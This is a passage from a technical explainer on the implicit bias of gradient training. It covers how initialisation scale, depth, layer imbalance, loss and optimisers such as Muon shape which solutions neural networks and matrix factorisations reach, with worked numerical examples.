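The term −4Gᵢ is a weighted sum of the i-th inputs of the training examples. If νₙ are the weights in this sum, then βᵢ = 2α² sinh(Σₙ νₙxₙᵢ). Computing them would mean following the errors through the whole of training, but the proof relies only on their existence. A perfect fit minimises a convex penalty Q among all perfect fits exactly when the derivative of Q with respect to each βᵢ has the form Σₙ νₙxₙᵢ. Inverting the sinh gives arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²) = Σₙ νₙxₙᵢ, so the fit meets this condition if the derivative of Q is arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²). Integrating that gives Q_α.

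The two limits follow from the shape of q. When α is large, βᵢ/α² is small and q(z) is close to z²/4, so Q_α is proportional to the sum of squared slopes. Training then finds the fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm, the square root of that sum. When α is small, βᵢ/α² is large and q(z) grows like |z| log|z|. The logarithm is nearly the same for all slopes of ordinary size, so Q_α becomes proportional to the ℓ1 norm, Σ|βᵢ|, which favours fits with many slopes at zero.

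### One equation, two slopes

Suppose the only training example has the input (2, 1) and the answer 2, so that every perfect fit satisfies 2β₁ + β₂ = 2. With one example there is a single number ν, and the solution has the form β₁ = 2α² sinh(2ν) and β₂ = 2α² sinh(ν). Substituting these into the equation gives

4α² sinh(2ν) + 2α² sinh(ν) = 2

At α = 1, ν is about 0.20 and the slopes are about (0.80, 0.39). At α = 0.1, ν must rise to about 2.28 to reach the same output. The sinh is then so steep that doubling its argument multiplies it about tenfold, so the first slope accounts for nearly all of the output.

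| Initial scale α | Slopes (β₁, β₂) | ℓ1 norm | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of large α | (0.80, 0.40) | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | (0.80, 0.39) | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | (0.95, 0.10) | 1.05 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | (0.995, 0.01) | 1.005 | 0.99 |
| Limit of small α | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The gradient for the slope β₁ is twice as large as the gradient for β₂. Both slopes grow in proportion to their gradients when the initial weights are large, but when the initial weights are small, the weights grow exponentially at rates set by those gradients. A modest difference in rate then makes β₁ much larger than β₂.

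In this model, the smallest possible sum of squared weights for given slopes is exactly Σ|βᵢ|. The small-α limit therefore reaches the minimum-norm solution, as the usual argument about small norms requires, and the solution is also sparse. In a linear model, gradient flow finds the perfect fit closest to its starting weights. Woodworth and colleagues show that this does not hold for every α here. The penalty for distance from the start has the same two limits as Q_α, but it differs in between and approaches the ℓ1 norm much faster.

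### Sparse rules need fewer examples

The difference between the two limits can determine whether a model generalises. Woodworth and colleagues considered random inputs with d coordinates, only r of which affect the answer. The minimum-ℓ1 fit predicts well from about r log d examples, while the minimum-ℓ2 fit needs on the order of d. With d = 1,000 and r = 5, these are about 35 and 1,000 examples, ignoring constant factors. Between these two numbers, a network with a large initialisation fits its training data perfectly but predicts badly.

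Sample size and initial scale can partly substitute for each other. In simulations, α had to be extremely small when the number of examples was close to the minimum needed for the ℓ1 fit, but a few more examples allowed a much larger α. The advantage also depends on the target. If all 1,000 inputs mattered about equally, a preference for sparse slopes would favour the wrong answer.

### How small is small enough

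The ℓ1 limit is harder to reach than the ℓ2 limit. Woodworth and colleagues give sufficient conditions for the solution's ℓ1 norm, or its squared ℓ2 norm, to come within a factor of 1 + ε of the smallest possible for a perfect fit. For the ℓ2 limit, it is enough for α to exceed a quantity that grows as a power of 1/ε and of the solution's norm. For the ℓ1 limit, their condition requires α to be below exp(−d/(ε‖β‖₁)), where ‖β‖₁ is the smallest ℓ1 norm of any perfect fit, and to satisfy a milder bound. With d = 50 inputs, ε = 0.1 and solutions of norm 1, α ≥ 7 is enough for the ℓ2 limit, but the ℓ1 condition requires α below about 10⁻²¹⁷.

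These conditions are sufficient, but many problems allow a much larger α. In the example above, β₂ shrinks in proportion to α, so α = 0.01 already gives a nearly sparse solution. The limit is harder to reach when different fits have nearly equal ℓ1 norms. If the input changes from (2, 1) to (1.1, 1) and the target to 1.1, the fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm is still (1, 0), but the two exponential rates are almost equal. At α = 0.01 the slopes are then about (0.71, 0.32), and bringing β₂ down to 0.01 takes an α of about 10⁻¹¹. Woodworth and colleagues also prove that Q_α can approximate the ℓ1 norm for all slopes at once only if α is smaller than d to a power of order −1/ε.

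Networks with very small initial weights also train slowly, because they start near a saddle point where all weights are zero. Woodworth and colleagues therefore suggest using the largest initialisation scale α at which the network still generalises.

### Experiments with ReLU networks

Diagonal linear networks, though a special case, describe part of how a ReLU network trains, but only part. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) splits the training of a ReLU network into changes in the direction of the first-layer weights and changes in the size of the weights in both layers. The sizes follow the same equations as a diagonal linear network, but the directions have no counterpart there.

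Woodworth and colleagues tested whether the transition also appears in ReLU networks by multiplying a standard random initialisation by α. For a small regression problem, they labelled ten points on a circle using a network with three hidden units, then trained networks of two, three and five layers on them. With a large α, the tangent features pointed in nearly the same direction after training as before. With a smaller α, their direction changed more, and test error could be lower.

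On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they trained a two-layer network with 5,000 hidden units and chose the best learning rate separately for each α. Test error was about 1.4% for α up to 2 and about 2.4% for α of 50 or more. Every network classified the whole training set correctly with a loss below 10⁻⁵, so failure to fit cannot explain the difference, as it could in the earlier comparison on photographs. A network with a frozen random hidden layer, in which only the output layer learned, had 2.7% error, so training the hidden layer helped only slightly at large α. A VGG-like network on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly.

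In all of these experiments, the standard initialisation, α = 1, lay just outside the kernel regime. Woodworth and colleagues read this as support for training near the boundary, since practitioners have put great effort into finding initialisations that work. The finding also means that shrinking a standard initialisation further may bring little improvement, and on MNIST the error was already at its lower level at α = 1.

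They also fitted curves through a few points using a ReLU network with one input and 10,000 hidden units. A small α gave straight segments between the points, and a large α gave smooth curves like cubic splines. Changing the relative size of the two layers' initial weights changed the smooth curves but not the straight segments. The same is true of the diagonal model. If the weights for β₂ in the example start three times as large as those for β₁, the large-α solution of 2β₁ + β₂ = 2 moves from (0.80, 0.40) to about (0.31, 1.38), while the small-α limit stays at (1, 0).

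### Depth

A diagonal network with L layers has slopes βᵢ = w₊ᵢᴸ − w₋ᵢᴸ. Woodworth and colleagues show that, at any depth, gradient flow on the squared loss again goes from the ℓ2 fit at large α to the ℓ1 fit at small α. The speed of the transition depends on depth, and with three or more layers α needs to be only polynomially small to approximate the ℓ1 norm. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, prove that infinitesimal initial weights bias the solution toward a small modified ℓ1 norm, both in deep diagonal networks and in a broader class of two-layer ones.

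This result counts against the claim that training finds small-norm solutions. In an L-layer diagonal network, a slope βᵢ requires a squared weight norm of at least |βᵢ|^(2/L), and the sum of these terms over all slopes is the ℓ1 norm only when L = 2. Suppose a three-layer network has two training examples, the input (1, −1, 0) with answer 0 and the input (11, 0, 5) with answer 11. The slopes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 2.2) both fit perfectly. The first set has the smaller ℓ1 norm, 2 against 2.2, so training from an infinitesimal start ends there. But the first set needs a squared weight norm of 2, while the second needs only 2.2^(2/3), or about 1.69. Training from a small initialisation therefore reaches neither the minimum-norm weights nor the sparser function.

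### Width and output scaling

Widening a network can have the same effect as enlarging its weights. Consider a two-layer linear network with k hidden units and weight matrices U and V, whose random initial entries have typical size α. Each entry of UVᵀ is a sum of k terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, so its size is about α²√k. The diagonal entries of UUᵀ and VVᵀ are sums of k squares, which do not cancel, so their size is about α²k. Woodworth and colleagues found that α²k determines whether the network is in the kernel regime. With k = 10,000 and α² = 0.001, the initial outputs are only about 0.1 in size, but α²k is 10, which puts the network in the kernel regime.

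Their theorem for this case requires the measurement matrices to commute. To test whether the pattern holds more generally, they trained the network to fill in a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 1 from 60 of its entries. When α²k was well below 1, the network found a solution close to the one with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values), which favours low rank. When α²k was well above 1, the unobserved entries hardly moved from their random starting values.

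A fixed multiplier on the output also matters. Chizat and colleagues considered two-layer networks that add up the outputs of m neurons and multiply the sum by a constant. A multiplier of 1/√m leads to the kernel regime as m grows, because each neuron then has to move only a little. With 1/m, each neuron must move by an amount that does not shrink to zero, so the features keep changing. In their tests, wider networks generalised poorly with the 1/√m multiplier, while test error stayed close to zero with 1/m. Increasing width therefore leads to the kernel regime only under particular scalings, including the standard random initialisation in the limit of infinite width.

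### Imbalance between layers

Two networks can also start with the same output scale and end in different regimes. Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, gave each layer of the diagonal network its own weights, so that each slope is a difference of products uv instead of squares. The regime then depends on the initial value of u² + v², which replaces 2α² in the formula for Q_α. Starting at u = v = 0.1 gives the bias of α = 0.1. Starting at u = 10 and v = 0.001 gives the same product, 0.01, but the bias of α ≈ 7, close to the ℓ2 limit. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so v changes while u stays almost constant, which makes the model nearly linear in v.

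In the product model, the imbalance u² − v² affected only the norm of the final weights. When there are more inputs than examples, the imbalance also changes the learned function.

A network can leave the kernel regime and still not reach a sparse solution. Azulay and colleagues prove that a two-layer fully connected linear network, in which every hidden unit receives every input, ends at the minimum-ℓ2 fit when trained from vanishingly small initial weights, even though its tangent kernel changes during training. On the example 2β₁ + β₂ = 2, this network would approach (0.80, 0.40), whereas the diagonal network approaches (1, 0).

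In ReLU networks, the direction of the imbalance matters as well as its size. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) compares starts in which the first layer learns faster with starts in which the later layer does. The first layer learns faster when its weights are small and those above it are large. In wide linear networks, both kinds of imbalance can produce lazy training, and only balanced starts give fast feature learning. In a two-layer ReLU network with small overall scale, a fast first layer quickly turns the neurons, changing which inputs each one responds to, so the features change even though the weights have moved only a short distance. A fast output layer at first leaves the neurons pointing where they started and only reweights them.

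Kunin and colleagues repeated the task of learning from a small ReLU network and found that test loss was lowest when the initial weights were small overall and the first layer learned quickly. In an image network, shrinking the first layer's initial weights also produced clearer edge detectors in that layer. Their theory does not cover deep nonlinear networks, so these results suggest, but do not establish, that the mechanism carries over to them.

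Noise can move a network out of the kernel regime during training. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues study SGD that randomly perturbs the labels at every step. The perturbations make the output weights oscillate, and because the steps are discrete, each oscillation tends to shrink the first-layer weights slightly. They prove that this process eventually takes a wide network out of the kernel regime if it starts there. In their experiments, label noise raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by about 1.5%, with no weight decay. Initial scale therefore determines the regime only if the training procedure doesn't move the network out of it, as label noise and weight decay can.

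### Classifiers keep moving after they fit the data

Training with the squared loss stops once the outputs match the targets, but with the logistic and cross-entropy losses the weights keep growing, and their direction can keep changing long after the network classifies every training example correctly.

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) shows that training favours solutions with a large normalised margin. With the exponential loss, the simplest case, an example with margin m contributes e⁻ᵐ. Scaling up the weights widens the differences between margins, so the examples with the smallest margins increasingly dominate the gradient, and further training mostly increases those margins. For a homogeneous network under gradient flow, once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of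 the normalised margin never decreases. This smoothed version approaches the normalised margin itself as training continues.

They also prove that any direction the weights settle into satisfies the first-order conditions for the problem

minimise ‖w‖² subject to yₙf(xₙ) ≥ 1 for every example

Training is thus biased toward a small norm relative to the margin, even without weight decay. The result does not guarantee that training reaches the minimum, because first-order conditions can also hold at other points. It also assumes that the network fits the data.

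The drift is extremely slow because the weight norm grows only as (log t) to the power 1/L. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST. The normalised margin was still rising slowly after 10,000 passes through the data at a constant learning rate. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin increased several times faster and the loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

### How far the loss has fallen

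Lyu and Li's theorem holds for every finite initial scale, which seems to conflict with the kernel regime at large α. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues, 2020) resolves the conflict by showing that the regime depends on both α and how long training runs. A large enough α keeps the network in the kernel regime until any fixed stopping time, but if α is fixed instead, the network always leaves that regime with enough training.

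As before, the fractional change in the features is roughly the output change divided by αᴸ. The training targets fix the output change under the squared loss, but under the exponential loss, reaching a loss of ε requires outputs of about log(1/ε), which grows without limit as ε approaches zero. With the exponential loss, the network therefore behaves like a kernel method while log(1/ε) is much smaller than αᴸ, and stops doing so when the two are comparable.

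For diagonal networks, Moroshko and colleagues also prove what happens when α grows and the loss ε shrinks while μ = αᴸ/log(1/ε) stays fixed. If the examples with the smallest margin stay the same throughout, the classifier approaches the one that minimises the penalty Q, with μ in place of αᴸ, among classifiers with margin at least 1. In a two-layer network, lowering the loss to ε thus has the same effect as dividing the initial weights by √log(1/ε). This factor is only about 3.4 at a loss of 10⁻⁵, so an ordinary training run does little to offset a large initial scale, which fits the difference in test error that persisted on MNIST.

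In their simulations, they trained a two-layer network on three data points in three dimensions. Starting from α = 100, the classifier began to leave the ℓ2 solution only when the loss had fallen to about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰. Even from α = 1, the loss had to fall to about 10⁻⁴³⁴ before the classifier came close to the ℓ1 solution. With smaller initial weights or deeper networks, the loss did not have to fall as far, but smaller weights also slowed the escape from the saddle at zero.

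Between the two limits, training can depart from the path predicted from Q. In one dataset, the examples closest to the decision boundary changed during training, and the classifier left the predicted path. Three-layer networks with a large α followed the path at first, but then turned toward a solution that minimises the sum of |βᵢ|^(2/3). Minimising this sum is equivalent to minimising the norm of the weights, which three-layer regression fails to do even from an infinitesimal initialisation. One three-layer run with a small α converged to a local minimum instead.

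## Learning one component at a time from small weights

Small initial weights slow the escape from the saddle at zero and also affect the order in which a network learns. Near that saddle, each component of the solution grows exponentially at its own rate, so the fastest can finish growing before the others have grown noticeably. Training then slows down near another saddle until the next component emerges. This pattern, called saddle-to-saddle dynamics, could explain a bias toward simple solutions without reference to norms, because training reaches solutions with few components first and stops adding components once the network fits the data.

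### Two components and the plateau between them

Suppose a two-layer linear network with two inputs and two outputs has to double the first input and copy the second. The target is a matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal, so it has a strong component with singular value 2 and a weak one with singular value 1. Assume that the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and that each component has its own weight u in the first layer and v in the second. A component with target strength s then contributes ½(s − uv)² to the loss, and gradient flow obeys

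du/dt = (s − uv)v  and  dv/dt = (s − uv)u

Let a = uv be the strength learned so far. The product rule gives da/dt = (s − a)(u² + v²). If u and v start equal, they stay equal, so u² + v² = 2a and

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

While a is small, it grows exponentially at rate 2s, and it levels off at s. The solution is

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a(0) − 1) exp(−2st))

which reaches half its target at t = log(s/a(0) − 1)/(2s). If both weights start at α, then a(0) = α².

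| Starting strength a(0) | Initial scale α | Strong component half learned at | Weak component half learned at | Share of weak component learned when the strong one is half learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.1 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 12% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 3.6 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁶ | 7.1 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |

With a starting strength of 10⁻⁶, the two strengths at t = 5 are about 1.99 and 0.02. The network then roughly doubles the first input and multiplies the second by almost zero, so its map is approximately rank one. The loss has fallen from 2.5 to just under 0.5 and stays there for a while. This plateau lies near a saddle, because the gradient for each weight of the weak component is proportional to the other weight, which is still close to zero. With a starting strength of 10⁻², the stages overlap, and the weak component has reached 30% of its target when the strong one reaches 90%.

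In *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) solve the same equation for a network whose two layers share weights. As a(0) approaches zero, each component rises abruptly from near zero at a time close to log(1/a(0))/(2s).

Extra layers lengthen the plateaus. For L layers with equal weights, *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) gives the growth rate as L a^(2−2/L)(s − a). With a starting strength of 10⁻⁶, the two components reach the halfway point at times of about 50 and 99 for three layers, compared with 3.6 and 6.9 for two. Li and colleagues conclude that the preference for low rank should appear at less extreme initial scales in deeper networks.

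In this example, training reaches the same solution from every starting point because the data determine the whole matrix. The initial scale affects only the path training takes, which matters if training stops early. When the data do not determine the whole matrix, the path also affects which solution training reaches.

### Filling in a matrix

In matrix completion, the training data are some of a matrix's entries and the test data are the rest. More generally, each training measurement can be a weighted sum of entries. Matrix factorisation writes the unknown matrix as a product UVᵀ, or UUᵀ if it is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, and trains the factors by gradient descent. The factorised model is a two-layer linear network. If the factors are wide enough, the product can have any rank, so the model itself does not restrict the solution to simple, low-rank matrices.

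Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, generated a 50 × 50 matrix of rank 2 and took 300 random measurements of it. Gradient descent on a full-width U, started near zero and run with small steps, reconstructed the matrix well. Gradient descent on the matrix entries themselves fitted the same measurements but reconstructed the matrix badly. The factorised solutions had nearly the smallest nuclear norm of any perfect fit, even when there were too few measurements to recover the matrix. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that as the initial scale and the step size shrink to zero, training converges to the perfect fit with the smallest nuclear norm.

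The nuclear norm of UUᵀ equals the sum of the squared entries of U, so the conjecture was a version of the claim that training finds small-norm solutions.

Gunasekar and colleagues proved their conjecture only for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that they give the same product in any order. Such matrices share a set of eigenvectors, so the problem splits into one equation per eigenvalue and behaves like a diagonal linear network. When the matrices do not commute, the order of the training steps affects the result, and the flow can move in directions the proof does not cover.

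*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) extended the theorem to any depth. However, according to *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020), the 2019 experiments found that deeper factorisations recovered low-rank matrices more accurately, which is hard to explain if every depth minimises the same norm. The 2019 paper conjectured that no norm describes the bias in general.

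### Norm against rank

Li and colleagues propose that training from very small weights behaves like a procedure they call greedy low-rank learning. The procedure starts with a rank-one matrix and runs gradient descent until the gradient vanishes. If the loss is not yet at its minimum, it adds one small column to U, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and runs gradient descent again. Each new column raises the rank limit by one, and the procedure stops once the matrix fits the data.

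This procedure led to a counterexample to the nuclear-norm conjecture. Consider a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix with the entry 1 in row 1, column 3, and the entry 100 both in row 1, column 4 and in row 2, column 3. Only these entries and their mirror images are known. One completion has rank 2 and a nuclear norm of 400. Another is the product of the vector (1, 100, 1, 100) with itself, so it has rank 1, and its nuclear norm is 20,002. Gradient flow from infinitesimal weights ends at the rank-one completion because the first direction to grow fits the data before a second can emerge. The squared weights then sum to 20,002, compared with 400 for the rank-2 completion.

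Li and colleagues prove the equivalence for the rank-one phase, provided that one direction grows strictly faster than all the others. They also prove that training ends at the resulting rank-one matrix if that matrix minimises the loss. For later phases, they assume that the flow approaches each saddle with some component along the direction of fastest escape, which they expect in typical cases. In their experiments on a 20 × 20 matrix, the path of gradient descent approached the greedy path as the initial weights shrank.

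Razin and Cohen found an even smaller problem in which training increases every norm. A 2 × 2 matrix has 1 in both off-diagonal positions, 0 in the bottom right corner and a missing entry x in the top left. Every value of x fits the known entries, and the nuclear norm and the sum of squared entries are smallest at x = 0. As x grows, the smaller singular value shrinks towards zero, so the matrix approaches rank one.

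The determinant of an exact fit is x·0 − 1·1 = −1, but under gradient flow from balanced layers, the determinant of the learned matrix never changes sign. Suppose it starts positive. If training has brought the off-diagonal entries to 1 and the bottom right entry to 0.01, the determinant is 0.01x − 1, so x must exceed 100 to keep it positive. If the bottom right entry is 0.001, x must exceed 1,000. The loss can therefore approach zero only if x goes to infinity, and every norm of the matrix grows with x.

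For many standard random initialisations, the determinant starts positive with probability one half. Multiplying the weights by α does not change its sign, so starting from smaller weights cannot prevent the divergence. A similar result holds when the data change slightly. If the corner entry is 0.01 instead of 0, training from a positive determinant can fit the data only with a finite x above 100, whereas the smallest nuclear norm needs an x close to zero. In the paper's experiments, x grew as the loss fell, although each run eventually left the predicted curve. Greater depth, smaller steps and smaller initial weights all strengthened the effect.

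These two examples show that a small start does not always lead to a small norm, but they do not prove that training minimises rank. Every exact solution of the 2 × 2 problem has rank 2, so training lowers the rank only in an approximate sense. A greedy procedure can also miss the lowest rank if it gets stuck at a poor solution and then adds another column.

### A recovery guarantee

*Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning* (Stöger and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) proves that under suitable conditions gradient descent finds the low-rank matrix that produced the data. The theorem covers random initial weights and finite step sizes, and it places no upper limit on the width of U.

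The main condition is the restricted isometry property, which requires the measurements to roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. Two different low-rank matrices then cannot produce the same data. For an n × n matrix of rank r, random Gaussian measurements satisfy the condition with high probability once their number exceeds a constant times n r² κ⁸, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero singular value of the true factor. The matrix-completion counterexamples violate this condition because a matrix whose only nonzero entry is an unobserved diagonal entry has rank one, but all its measurements are zero.

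Stöger and Soltanolkotabi divide training into three phases. At first, gradient descent acts like the power method, which finds the leading eigenvectors of a matrix by multiplying by it repeatedly. The factor U turns towards the leading directions of a matrix built from the measurements. The relevant components of U then grow away from the saddle at zero. Finally, U converges to the true factor, up to an error that depends on the initialisation scale α. The bound on this error shrinks as α to the power 21/16, so making α ten times smaller makes the bound about twenty times smaller, while the number of steps grows only with log(1/α).

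The theorem requires very small initial weights if the components differ much in strength. For a factor U with at least n columns, the main term in the sufficient condition on α is (2κ²) to the power −6κ², which is 1/64 when κ = 1 but about 2 × 10⁻²² when κ = 2. The guarantee also does not settle the dispute over norm and rank, because minimising the nuclear norm would recover the same matrix from such measurements.

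### Narrow networks inside wide ones

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends this analysis beyond linear networks. It measures simplicity by the number of effective units a solution needs. A unit is a neuron in a fully connected layer, a kernel (a small filter that slides across an image) in a convolutional layer, or an attention head (which combines information from different positions in the input) in a transformer. Fewer effective units mean lower rank in a linear network and fewer kinks in a ReLU network.

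Suppose a network with one hidden neuron has reached the best fit that one neuron allows, so its gradient is zero. If we add a second neuron with zero weights, the wider network computes the same function and its gradient is also zero. The same is true if we split the neuron into two copies that divide its output weight between them. Zhang and colleagues prove that every zero-gradient point of a narrow network reappears this way in any wider network of the same architecture. If the wider network can fit the data better, these points are usually saddles.

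They also prove that certain relations between units last for the rest of training. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they remain identical under gradient flow. In many architectures, a neuron whose weights are all zero stays at zero. In ReLU networks, neurons with proportional weights stay proportional. Each relation defines an invariant manifold, a set of weights that gradient flow never leaves once inside. On such a manifold, a wide network behaves like a narrower one.

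In a saddle-to-saddle transition, training leaves a saddle with h effective units, follows the manifold for h + 1 units and slows down near the best fit available there. Theorems establish that these saddles and manifolds exist for any training set, including in deep networks. The claim that training follows this route has weaker support, from arguments that Zhang and colleagues call heuristic. They analyse simplified equations near zero for two kinds of two-layer network, then argue that the same reasoning applies at each later saddle.

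### Data and initialisation as causes of stages

In a two-layer linear network, the stages of learning come from the data. All hidden units grow together, but they grow fastest along the direction with the largest singular value. If the singular values are 2 and 1 and the initial weights are about 0.001, Zhang and colleagues' theorem implies that the weights in the weaker direction are still about 0.03 when those in the stronger direction reach about 1.

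In networks whose units are quadratic in their first-layer weights, such as linear attention (attention without the usual softmax), the random initial weights create the stages instead. The simplest equation with this behaviour is dv/dt = v², with solution v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t). If two units start at 0.010 and 0.008, the larger one reaches 1 at t = 99, when the other is still at 0.038. Under exponential growth, the smaller unit would be at 0.8 when the larger one reached 1. Small initial differences between attention heads therefore become large, and the network activates one head at a time.

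The two causes lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues tested in simulations. When they made all the singular values equal, so that no direction had an advantage, the linear network left the saddle at zero and learned everything at once. Linear attention still learned in stages, though its plateaus were shorter. Adding units hardly changed the linear network's loss curve but shortened the plateaus in linear attention, because the largest random starting values lie closer together when there are more of them.

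Some networks do not fit the pattern. A linear network with a single output can express its whole target with one unit, so it has no intermediate stages. Networks with tanh activations, which are nearly linear near zero, also develop rank-one weights at first. But tanh is not homogeneous, so these weights do not lie on an invariant manifold and need not lead the network to a one-unit saddle.

### Starting with larger weights

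Zhang and colleagues found that the plateaus shorten gradually as the scale of an ordinary random initialisation increases. At intermediate scales, the network still learned its components roughly in order of strength, but without clear plateaus between them.

Eftekhari and Zygalakis (2021), in *Limitations of Implicit Bias in Matrix Sensing*, measured how a larger initialisation affects the solution. They took 240 random measurements of a 30 × 30 matrix of rank 2 and started U with an overall norm of 0.001, 1 or 1,000. Test error rose with the starting norm. At each norm, a low-rank U gave a lower test error than a high-rank one, and the difference was much clearer at norms of 1 and 1,000. At 1,000, neither U recovered the matrix.

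The rank of the initial weights therefore matters as well as their size. In a linear network, Zhang and colleagues observed learning in stages even from large initial weights, provided these were close to low rank. The loss first dropped quickly, because the network did not start near a saddle, and then went through plateaus. They conjecture that learning in stages depends on how far the initial weights are from the manifolds with few effective units. Very small random weights are close to all of these manifolds, while large random weights are almost certainly far from them.

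### Deep nonlinear networks

For deep ReLU networks, the proofs mainly cover how the weights first move away from zero. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) study the direction in which the loss falls fastest as training leaves zero. They prove that along this direction, the largest singular value of the weight matrix in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other. The guaranteed factor is only 2 in layer 16, so the preference for low rank may be mild. They suggest, but do not prove, that training then visits saddles of increasing rank.

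In *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, Kumar and Haupt (2025) study saddles that homogeneous networks reach later in training, where some neurons have zero weights. If training comes close enough to such a saddle, it stays nearby for a long time while the small weights turn towards particular directions and remain small, much as they do near the origin early in training. In their experiments, training then moved to another saddle of the same kind. They say that proving saddle-to-saddle dynamics for the whole of training is an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

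A smooth deep network can also learn several features in a single escape. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) analyse single-output networks whose first r layers start at a small scale ε and whose other layers start at ordinary size. The time to leave the saddle grows as log(1/ε) for r = 2 and as (1/ε)^(r − 2) for r ≥ 3. With ε = 0.001, these factors are about 7 for r = 2, 1,000 for r = 3 and a million for r = 4. The exponent depends on the number of layers that start with small weights, not on the total depth.

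Their target contained several nonlinear features, but they all grew together, in proportions that the data and the target fixed beforehand. The theory requires some linear correlation between inputs and answers, and it covers only the first escape. Even so, it shows that a long plateau followed by a sudden drop in loss does not mean the network learned only one feature.

### An optimiser that skips the saddles

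Muon, a recent optimiser, has become one of the standard choices for large models, including DeepSeek-V4. It treats each layer's gradient as a matrix and sets all its nonzero singular values to 1 before taking a step, so strong and weak directions move at the same speed.

In the two-component example, the weights u and v of each component now grow at a constant rate, whatever the target strength. They start near zero and equal t after time t, so a = t² for both components. The weak component finishes at t = 1 and the strong one at t = √2 ≈ 1.41. The weak component is therefore complete when the strong one is half learned, whereas under gradient descent from 10⁻⁶ the weak component had reached only 0.1% at that point.

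*Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (Rhee, Simon and Karkada, 2026) confirms this behaviour with calculations and simulations, though not with full proofs. When it starts from very small weights, Muon still ends with weights of nearly equal size in both layers, as gradient descent does. The norm of its weights is therefore small for the matrix it learns, even though it skips the low-rank stages. So a small final norm is not evidence that training added components one by one.

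Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, tested whether losing the stages harms generalisation. In their simplest task, a network translated from seven input formats to seven output formats, all encoding the same four items. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations, and networks trained with SGD and with a simplified version of Muon both fitted these perfectly. The SGD network also produced correct outputs for the combinations left out of training, and its hidden layer had a rank of about 4. The simplified Muon network memorised the training pairs and did poorly on the others.

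A small transformer gave a similar result. It learned to move around a circle of eight numbers by 1, 2 or 3 places forwards and by 1 or 3 places backwards. When trained with SGD, it handled the unseen move of 2 places backwards almost as well as 2 places forwards, but it did badly on the unseen move when trained with Muon.

But learning in stages is not always better. Dragutinović and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits with an extra pixel whose position revealed the digit. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on the digit's shape for longer than Muon did and scored better on images without the pixel, but Muon scored better when the pixel was bright. SGD concentrates on the strongest feature first, which helps only if that feature remains reliable on new data. All of these tasks were small, and Dragutinović and colleagues leave open what happens in large models.

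### Noise from small batches

Jacobs and Burkholz argue that Muon works so well despite lacking this simplicity bias because training normally uses small batches of examples, whose gradients are noisy. For a single component, Muon uses only the sign of the gradient, so without noise, gradients of 0.1 and 0.2 both produce a step of size 1. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the gradient often flips its sign, which reduces the average steps to about 0.08 and 0.16. The average step is then nearly proportional to the gradient again.

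For a two-layer linear network with strong noise, Jacobs and Burkholz derive the average growth rate √a(s − a), up to a common rescaling of time. Larger components are now learned first, but because √a is much larger than a near zero, the components do not stay long near the saddle. In the two-component example, when both components start near zero, the weak one is 31% learned by the time the strong one is half learned. This result is between those for gradient descent from small weights and Muon without noise. Jacobs and Burkholz note that their equation lacks the pronounced delays they saw in simulations with real small batches, possibly because they assumed an overly simple kind of noise. Adding layers brings the delays back, and as the number of layers grows, the equation approaches that of two-layer gradient descent.

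Restoring the order does not lead to the same final solution as gradient descent. In a two-layer diagonal network with a small balanced start, noisy Muon minimises the sum of |βᵢ|^(3/2), while gradient descent minimises the sum of |βᵢ|. On the earlier example 2β₁ + β₂ = 2, noisy Muon therefore finds slopes of about (0.89, 0.22), while gradient descent finds the sparse (1, 0). With L layers the exponent is 1 + 1/L, so deeper networks come closer to sparsity. In a test with 20 layers, training with small batches recovered a sparse target, whereas training on the full dataset reached a low loss with a dense and inaccurate solution.

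The evidence from larger models is weaker. Jacobs and Burkholz trained a small vision transformer on the ImageNet photographs and found that smaller batches gave weights of lower effective rank. In a language model with 162 million weights, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6% at a fixed learning rate, and by 0.3% when the learning rate grew with the batch. These measurements come from the end of training, so they do not show whether the models learned their features in sequence. Small batches also do not always restore the bias. When Dragutinović and colleagues used them in the task with seven formats, the simplified Muon still memorised its training pairs.

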